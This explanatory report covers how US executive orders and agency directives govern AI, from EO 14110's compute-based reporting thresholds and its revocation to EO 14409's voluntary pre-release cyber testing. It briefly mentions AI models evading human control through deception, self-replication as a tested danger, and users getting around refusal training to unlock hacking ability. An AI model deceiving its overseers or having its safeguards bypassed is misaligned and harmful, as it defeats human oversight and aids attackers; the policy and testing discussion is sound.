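# How US executive orders and agency directives govern AI safety and competition

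## What can a president order about AI, and whom does the order bind?

The United States government sets policy on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and on control of the chips, computing power and data behind it, mainly through executive orders and agency directives. An executive order is a signed, numbered instruction from the president to the executive branch. An agency directive is any instruction that a federal agency issues under its own authority, such as a memorandum to other agencies or a letter to a single company. Congress could settle the same questions by statute but has passed no general AI safety law, so Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have made much of AI policy by order since 2023. Trump has revoked the broadest of Biden's orders.

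### Where an order gets its force

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, courts hold that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power that Article II of the Constitution gives the president or one that Congress has delegated.

Article II puts the president at the head of the executive branch and the armed forces, so the president can order the Commerce Department to test AI models or the military to secure its networks. To tell a private company how to build or sell a model, the president normally also needs authority from a statute.

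Some statutes give the president broad powers over companies. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic. Biden used the act in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models.

Under a procedure that President Kennedy laid down in 1962, the White House budget office circulates a draft order and Justice Department lawyers check that it is legal. Three rounds of comments are common, according to Richards. But presidents can skip these steps without legal consequence, and they have issued some important orders that way. Agencies sometimes ask for an order themselves, because one agency usually cannot bind another but the president can.

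### Youngstown and the tariff ruling

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and head off a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court struck the order down in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts now rely less on the majority opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who asked how a president's act relates to the will of Congress:

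- **Congress has authorised the act.** The president is at his strongest, with his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate.
- **Congress is silent.** The president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends heavily on events.
- **Congress is opposed.** The president is at his weakest, and wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Truman lost here: Congress had provided other ways to seize plants, and he used none of them.

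A president has strong authority to require licences for exports of AI chips, because a 2018 statute provides for export licences. If he instead ordered every developer to get federal approval before releasing a model in the United States, and cited no statute, he would have to rely on Article II, which contains little about domestic commerce. The order would probably be struck down. Citing national security would help him somewhat. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to closely examine the president's reasons for barring travellers from certain countries, but a broadly worded immigration statute also supported that order. Presidents have the weakest authority over spending. When Trump told agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, a federal appeals court held that only Congress could attach that condition.

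Some AI controls rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the statute at issue in the Supreme Court's latest ruling on delegated power. The act lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" or prohibit imports, exports and other dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Trump read "regulate" to include tariffs and imposed duties of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. The act's list of powers does not mention duties, which Congress names explicitly when it means to delegate them, and no earlier president had used the act to impose any.

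The six justices in the majority disagreed on whether they needed the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of vast economic or political weight must show clear authorisation from Congress. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues applied it. They saw no exception for emergency statutes, and noted that the Court had already refused to make one in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a case about cancelling student debt. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

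The ruling probably changes less for AI than the headlines suggested. The Court treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of IEEPA, so a ban on American investment in Chinese AI companies looks safe. But a president cannot use the act to put a tariff on foreign chips, and a tax on exported chips would conflict with the Constitution's ban on export taxes. A president also could not count on a vague word in another statute to authorize a licensing system for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time).

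A president who loses in court under one statute can also turn immediately to another. The administration imposed replacement tariffs within hours of its defeat, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It used Section 122 of the Trade Act, which caps the tariff rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days.

### The agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells other agencies how to buy and use technology. In the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls.

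The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, its director decides which AI models have cyber capabilities strong enough for special handling. That order uses the name "Department of War", a secondary name for the Defense Department since September 2025. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes, brings antitrust cases and defends the government in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president, and Trump has contested that independence.

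### From handshake to licence requirement

These agencies have instruments of very different strength, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | AI example | Who must obey | On refusal | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Industry accord, September 2026 | Nobody | No legal penalty | Hardly: it creates no legal duty |
| Voluntary framework | Pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409 | Agencies must set it up; developers may decline | No penalty under the order | Hardly: the order creates no enforceable rights |
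| Agency guidance | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | No penalty | Rarely |
| OMB memorandum | April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI | Federal agencies | Pressure from OMB, including over budgets | Rarely: outsiders seldom have grounds to sue |
| Purchasing condition | Contract terms against ideological bias in AI models | Companies that sell to the government | Loss of the contract | Yes, in bid protests and contract disputes |
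| Binding operational directive | Directives that Trump told CISA to issue in Executive Order 14409 | Civilian federal agencies | No fine; pressure from OMB and Congress | Rarely |
| Rule made after notice and comment | Treasury rule on US investment in Chinese AI, in effect since January 2025 | Everyone within its scope, companies included | Fines, and prosecution for wilful violations | Usually, on legality, procedure and reasoning |
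| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | The company that receives it | Fines and prosecution | Only narrowly |

Only a rule or an "is-informed" letter binds a company that does not want government business. A binding operational directive is compulsory only for civilian agencies, but it can still harm their suppliers. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security directed agencies to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Kaspersky sued and lost, partly because Congress had meanwhile banned its products by statute, so striking down the directive would not have helped the company.

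The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, but its freedom has limits. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order by President Clinton that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced striking workers. A purchasing condition on AI could fail in the same way if it conflicted with a statute.

To make a rule by notice and comment, an agency publishes a draft, invites public comments, answers the important ones and then issues a final text. The Treasury held two rounds of comments on its investment rule and worked on it for more than a year. In December 2025 Congress put similar investment controls into a defence act, which gives them a firmer legal basis than an emergency order can.

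The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs an export licence for a particular item or customer. The requirement takes effect immediately. Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind most lawsuits against agencies, so the company can only argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

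That act does not cover the president either. Opponents of an executive order therefore usually sue the officials who carry it out.

The government uses the weaker instruments partly by preference. The September 2026 accord came out of a White House meeting with technology executives, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

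### The closing clauses

Nearly every modern executive order ends with the same few sentences, which determine much of what the order can do. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes them.

Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so an agency may not take a step that a statute forbids, even if the order calls for it. Courts disagree about how much this clause can protect an order from legal challenge. In 2002 a federal appeals court relied on such a clause when it upheld President George W. Bush's order on construction contracts. In the sanctuary-cities case, another court refused to uphold an order on that basis because the order plainly commanded something unlawful.

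Agencies must also carry out executive orders with money that Congress has appropriated, because an order cannot provide new funding. Executive Order 14409 calls for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

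Under a third clause, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. If a developer lent the NSA an unreleased model under the voluntary framework and the agency handled it carelessly, the developer could not sue under the order, even though the order calls for confidentiality. It would need to base its claim on a contract or a statute. The clause does not stop anyone from arguing that the order itself is illegal.

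Another standard sentence preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Section 3 of the order, on frontier models, states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. But the Commerce Department's export powers come from a statute, and the order left them intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the department used those powers against Anthropic.

### Why orders are easy to undo

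An order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or revokes it. A new president can do that with a signature on the first day. Richards gives the example of a rule requiring federal contractors to post a notice about union membership, which President George H. W. Bush imposed in 1992, Clinton revoked in 1993, George W. Bush restored in 2001, and Obama revoked again in 2009. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months.

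Agency actions taken under an order can remain in effect after the order is revoked. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump told his advisers to review every policy, directive and regulation that had come out of it, according to the text reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. A finished rule is harder to remove, because the agency normally has to go through notice and comment again and give good reasons for the change, which a court can reject. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court threw out the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. Export rules are easier to change because Congress exempted them from notice and comment.

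### The main AI orders since 2023

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose members include Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot by itself bind a company.

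The White House lists Trump's AI orders on its page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, though in early October the list still lacked the September order. The table also includes Biden's orders and orders on investment, cybersecurity and biology that affect AI.

| Date | Executive order | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2023 | 14105 | Restricts US investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology |
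| 30 October 2023 | 14110 | Sets a government-wide programme on AI safety; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| 14 January 2025 | 14141 | Opens federal land to AI data centres; Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 |
| 16 January 2025 | 14144 | Strengthens federal cybersecurity, partly with AI; Trump amended it in June 2025 |
| 20 January 2025 | 14148 | Revokes dozens of Biden's orders, including 14110 |
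| 23 January 2025 | 14179 | Calls for an AI action plan and a review of actions taken under 14110 |
| 5 May 2025 | 14292 | Tightens oversight of risky biological research and calls for new rules on screening synthetic DNA orders |
| 6 June 2025 | 14306 | Amends 14144 and narrows its AI provisions |
| 23 July 2025 | 14318 | Speeds up permits for data centres |
| 23 July 2025 | 14319 | Bars agencies from buying AI models with ideological bias |
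| 23 July 2025 | 14320 | Promotes exports of American AI systems |
| 24 November 2025 | 14363 | Starts the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme of AI for science |
| 11 December 2025 | 14365 | Directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws |
| 2 June 2026 | 14409 | Sets up voluntary pre-release testing and orders stronger cyber defences |
| 29 September 2026 | *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* | Replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in federal documents |

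## What did the 2023 order require, and what survived its revocation?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set the direction of federal AI policy from October 2023 until Trump revoked it in January 2025. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and covered subjects including immigration, civil rights, competition, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 150 tasks in the order, led by more than 50 agencies and offices. The most common subject was hiring, with 21 tasks on bringing AI specialists into government.

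All 150 were instructions to parts of the government. But in section 4.2 Biden told the commerce secretary to put duties on private companies.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 covered any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. Biden defined the term largely by what a model can do. The model had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), be trained on broad data and work in many contexts. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards to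 keep users from its dangerous abilities.

A company with such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- training under way or planned, and how it protected that work from intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could use to run a copy), and how it guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

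NIST was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, a company had to submit the results of any tests it had already run on four dangers: helping people make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to submit, and it did not need permission to train or release a model.

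Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The definition alone would have been hard to apply, because a developer cannot list the abilities of a model it has not yet trained. Biden therefore added numerical thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. He based the threshold for models on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), BIS, the department's export-control bureau, proposed some changes to the thresholds.

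| What a company had to report | Threshold in the order | Commerce's proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A model in general | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links of over 300 gigabits per second, at one site or several |

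### Working out which side of the line a model falls on

A developer can estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to correct its parameters takes about four more per parameter.

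Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is a little over a third of the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report it. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 20% above the threshold.

That second result depends on how a company counts operations. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and a company that counted each step as one operation would get 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. BIS addressed this in its 2024 proposal by counting such a step as two operations.

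The operation count also depends on the model's design. Some models send each token through only part of their network, so the formula counts only the parameters in use. A model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them at a time, and trains on 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is far below the threshold, even though the model is larger than the first one above.

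The compute threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A model with 20 billion parameters would cross it after training on 1 trillion tokens of genetic or protein sequence, which takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

The cluster threshold is consistent with the general threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster running at its full theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach that total in a million seconds, or under 12 days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that speed, so about a month is more realistic. In 2023 such a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the numerical precision then usual for training.

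### Compute as a proxy for risk

Compute has a great advantage as a trigger because developers can estimate it from the planned model size and amount of data, months before they can test anything. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them with ample resources. The threshold for models was then above "all or virtually all models in use".

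The argument against the compute threshold is that developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of training compute. They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or have a model use more computing power on each answer after training, which the threshold doesn't count. The data a model is trained on can also matter more than the amount of compute, as Biden partly conceded by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

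A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, because cheaper chips push unremarkable models over it and better methods let dangerous ones stay under it. Biden told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, and BIS expected the updates to limit how many more companies had to report.

How much these faults matter depends on what a company must do once it crosses the threshold. Section 4.2 required it to file reports, and BIS estimated the total burden on all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have some extra paperwork, and the government would know no less about a dangerous model below it than before the order. The same errors would be much more serious if crossing the threshold meant needing a licence. Commerce moved toward such a requirement in its January 2025 rule on chip exports, which also restricted exports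 of model weights above a compute threshold. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes that threshold as a proxy for capability borrowed from Biden's order. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### The Defense Production Act as a source of authority

Commerce based the reporting duties on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A 2012 order had already delegated this power to Commerce, which routinely uses it to survey defence suppliers.

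BIS argued that weapons makers, intelligence contractors and cybersecurity companies were starting to build on AI, so the government needed to know who could supply advanced models, whether those models worked reliably, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS said the government also needed warning of what an adversary might do with such a model. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and protection of critical infrastructure, and section 705 keeps companies' answers confidential.

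The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. According to Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would have to share with the department "every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. The department did not say which companies had received the survey.

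Critics thought the president was stretching the Defense Production Act, a wartime statute. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that the order grew out of worries about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, while the act exists for national defence. *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, from the advocacy group National Taxpayers Union, called the AI provisions an overreach and urged Congress to reconsider the act.

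No court ruled on the matter before Trump revoked the order. The government would have had a respectable case, since section 4.2(a) asked only for information and section 705 gives it broad power to demand information, though continuous reporting on safety tests is quite different from a normal industrial survey. An order that told companies how to build their models would have been much harder to defend. Lawfare, a legal publication, made a similar distinction in February 2026, when officials threatened to use the act in a dispute over AI safety guardrails. The legal questions depend on what the government demands. Congress wrote the act's core powers with steel mills and tank factories in mind, and they fit AI awkwardly.

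A president who wanted to bring back the reports Biden's order required would also need Congress to keep the Defense Production Act in force. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the act lapsed from October to November 2025. In December 2025, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not list section 705 among the few provisions that never expire.

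### NIST's guidance and the AI Safety Institute

Biden gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to write guidance for developers. NIST had to extend two of its frameworks to cover generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. One was the AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and handling risks, and the other was its framework for writing secure software. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-team tests and start developing ways to measure dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether a model could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

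NIST published drafts of the two companion documents in April 2024 and final versions that July. The one on generative AI lists a dozen risks, including easier access to information about weapons and false statements that sound confident, and suggests about 200 voluntary actions to address them.

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Raimondo announced that NIST would host a new AI Safety Institute to help carry out this work. The following February, she named its leaders and announced a consortium of companies and research groups to advise on subjects such as red-teaming. Raimondo created the institute and the order does not mention it, so revoking the order did not abolish it.

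### Two rules that Commerce never finished

The January survey was a one-off, so continued reporting required a standing rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed one on 11 September 2024. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) quotes Under Secretary Alan Estevez as saying that the rule would help the department "understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

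Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and 14 days to fix any incomplete answer. Once its large training runs had stopped, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The duty would cover any American company or resident, as well as universities and other non-profit organisations.

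The second proposal, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (29 January 2024), concerned foreign customers who rent American computing power. A foreign company that cannot buy advanced chips can often rent them by the hour. Cloud providers would have to verify who their foreign customers were and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's order had set an interim test for such a model, which was training that used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the threshold. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to make the same checks and pass on the same information. BIS officials compared these requirements to the "know your customer" checks that other industries already make.

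This proposal had a different legal basis from the reporting rule. Biden's message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*) ties the cloud duties to the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, so they rested on IEEPA, the emergency powers act. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, Trump had already told Commerce to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Biden added the resellers and the reports on AI training.

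Cloud companies objected. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, filed *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed methods would not work.

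Neither proposal became a final rule. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, lists both *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as unfinished. Commerce does not appear to have formally withdrawn either one.

BIS never finished the reporting rule, probably because it ran out of time. It published its proposal more than ten months after Biden signed the order, and when comments closed on 11 October 2024, he had about 100 days left in office. A finished rule would have been harder for Trump's officials to undo than the order.

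### How much of the order did agencies carry out?

The best count comes from Stanford researchers, who checked each of the order's 150 tasks. They marked a task as implemented only if they found public evidence of it apart from the White House's own fact sheets. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that after 90 days they could confirm 11 of the 21 tasks the White House described as complete. After 180 days they confirmed 49 of 69. Another 11 were in progress, and they found no conclusive evidence for the remaining nine. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* reports that agencies had completed 54 of the 150 tasks and started another 25. The team last updated its tracking in June 2024, so these figures miss the order's last seven months.

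The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a more favorable result. It reported in 2024 that agencies had fully carried out all 13 tasks it examined, which were due by March of that year. The two results are compatible because GAO chose tasks with clear expectations, which are easier to complete and to check, and its auditors can ask agencies for documents that outsiders never see.

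Even the Stanford figures are better than the record on earlier orders. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, studied two AI orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the three texts into 45 duties and searched public sources for evidence on each in October and November 2022, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where a duty was vague. They could confirm that agencies had met 11 duties. Agencies had missed seven, and the evidence on 26 was inconclusive (the paper's figures leave one duty unaccounted for). Under the two orders, agencies more often met duties that had a deadline and a definite product. They met none of the act's four deadlines.

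Lawrence and her colleagues also looked for the plans in which agencies were supposed to describe their powers to regulate AI, and found that only five of 41 agencies had posted one. The posted plans varied widely in detail. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant statutes and more than 32 collections of information, while the Energy Department wrote "None" in every section.

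GAO's later report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 94 AI duties that applied across the government in July 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order. The duties come from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. GAO did not measure how many of these duties agencies had met, but it did follow up on 35 recommendations it had made to 19 agencies in December 2023 about carrying out existing AI requirements, and found that the agencies had acted on four.

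The number of completed tasks is decent evidence that agencies paid attention to the order, but not that anyone became safer, because a hiring survey counts as much as a compulsory report on testing models for biological weapons risks. The White House declared the reporting duty complete in January 2024. Stanford's researchers kept it at "in progress" because Commerce would not say who had to comply, and because the duty would require continuing collection and review. Companies' answers are confidential, and nothing public shows that a report led the government to act or a company to change a model. Secrecy makes sense for details of how a model might help build a weapon, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the most important part of the order worked.

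### What lapsed and what lasted

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 (through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148) along with many of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". After Trump's advisers reviewed the actions taken under Biden's order, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, according to the text in Counsel Stack. Trump also asked for an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

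The Trump administration complained that Biden had burdened AI companies with government control and so put American leadership at risk. This fairly describes what some of his officials might have liked to do later, but it is less convincing as a criticism of section 4.2, which required reports from perhaps 15 rich companies at most.

| Outcome | Part of Biden's programme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
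| Lapsed | Reports on training runs, safety tests and clusters | Ended with the order |
| Lapsed | The 10^26 threshold as a federal reporting line | California used the same figure in its frontier AI law of September 2025 |
| Lapsed | Reports on foreign customers who train large models | Never took effect |
| Rewritten | OMB's memoranda on using and buying AI | OMB replaced both in April 2025 |
| Rewritten | AI Safety Institute | Commerce renamed it CAISI in June 2025 |
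| Rewritten | Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Trump called for new rules in May 2025 |
| Continued | NIST's risk framework and technical standards | A statute requires this work |
| Continued | Agencies' yearly inventories of their AI uses | Congress wrote the duty into law in December 2022 |
| Continued | Chief AI officers in agencies | OMB kept them in its 2025 memorandum |
| Continued, but unfinished | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Trump's 2021 order calls for them, but Commerce has no final rule |

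Most of what survived also had support in a statute or in one of Trump's own orders. Agencies' inventories of their AI uses show how much such support can matter. Trump first required the inventories in 2020, and at least 47% of the agencies that Lawrence and her colleagues examined had not published one by late 2022. Congress then required them by law. By 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times the number in 2023, according to a summary of a Brookings Institution study by Digital Government Hub (2026). Part of that increase must come from agencies using more AI.

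Some of Biden's ideas have also come back under Trump. Congressional Research Service analysts noted that certain tasks in Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, resemble tasks in the order Trump revoked. Biden had told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try out AI tools that find and repair flaws in government software, and Trump told CISA to expand such tools. Trump also again arranged for the government to see powerful models early, but this time developers may refuse. Whether a model is covered depends on a classified measure of its cyber capabilities, which testers can apply only once the model exists.

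## How does the government test frontier models before release?

Before June 2026 the federal government had no general procedure for examining AI models before release, though CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had agreements with a few developers. In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a secret test of hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement under which developers would lend the government their strongest models. The White House has not published the arrangement, so outsiders have to judge it by the order's text and by what happened to particular models, above all OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

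### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos, a new model with powerful cyber capabilities, with selected partners but not the general public, The Information reported. Such a model can help attackers as well as defenders find software flaws, and officials who had mostly left AI developers alone began to want to examine models before release. On 5 May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

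Drafts of an executive order were circulating by then. One gave the government 90 days with a model before launch, while some of the companies wanted about 14, according to The Portland Medium. Trump was expected to sign on 21 May, but the White House pulled the order that day and began revising it. The bigger change was probably to the length of the review, not to whether it was voluntary. Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026), which relies on CBS News, describes the revision as a move toward voluntary sharing, but New Kerala's *White House to Propose Voluntary Pre-Review of Advanced AI Models* (2026) had already described the review as voluntary on the morning of 21 May. Officials had fought for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

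The order that Trump signed 12 days later allows up to 30 days. The difference matters a lot because companies now release models so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and began releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 56 days later, on 3 September. A 90-day review would have taken longer than that.

### Section 3, step by step

The agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define the term.

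A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. The government's tasks are secret, but public tests of the same kind suggest what they might measure. A tester gives the model some software and sees which of three stages it reaches: finding a bug, turning the bug into a building block for an attack (an "exploitation primitive"), or combining several of these into a complete, working attack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, reached the second stage against the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete attack on its own. The agencies could have set their threshold at any of these stages.

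A model's score also depends on how the tester runs the test. On ExploitGym, a benchmark from researchers at Berkeley, all three versions of GPT-5.6 did better when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so a tester with a small computing budget would underrate them. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may also score badly, even though someone who got around that training could use it for serious hacking. To measure the underlying ability, testers need a version with weaker safeguards or none.

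**The designation.** The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The phrase could refer to the threshold or to the verdict on each model, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, reads it as covering both. The director must consult the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department, but none of them has a veto. The order sets no deadline for a verdict and provides no appeal.

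A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the text in the Federal Register, these partners get the model before the public does, but the time between the two releases isn't fixed. News reports often describe the government's access as starting 30 days before public release. The framework must include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and how the government may use the model. These rules matter to developers because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, a federal store of sensitive model details would be a target for attackers.

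The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. The order has no criteria for choosing the partners.

**No licensing.** The clause against mandatory licensing closes the section, and it also covers preclearance and permits.

### One model's path

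Suppose a developer is finishing a model called Heron and wants to give trusted partners access to it on 1 March 2027. If the developer takes part in the framework, the process might go like this.

| Date | What happens | What the order settles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether Heron is covered and lends testers a nearly finished version | The developer may ask, but need not |
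| 4 to 22 January | Testers run the classified benchmark | No time limit |
| 22 January | The NSA director finds that Heron is above the threshold | The director decides after consulting others |
| 30 January | The government's access period begins | At most 30 days before release to partners |
| February | The developer and officials agree on a bank, a power company and a maker of security software as partners | A joint choice, without criteria |
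| 1 March | The partners receive Heron | The developer picks the date |
| 29 March | The developer releases Heron to the public | The developer picks the date |

Twelve weeks pass between the first request and the public release, although the order allows the government only 30 days of access. The order sets no time limit for the designation or the partners' head start. A developer could shorten the process by asking while it is still training the model, but the answer would be less reliable because the model would still be changing.

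Suppose the testers discover on 20 February that Heron can break into a widely used firewall. They can tell the developer, who may add safeguards or postpone the release, but Section 3 does not let them block it. To do that, they would have to persuade the company or use another statute, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

If Heron had scored just below the threshold, the developer could have released it to everyone on 22 January.

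### GPT-5.6

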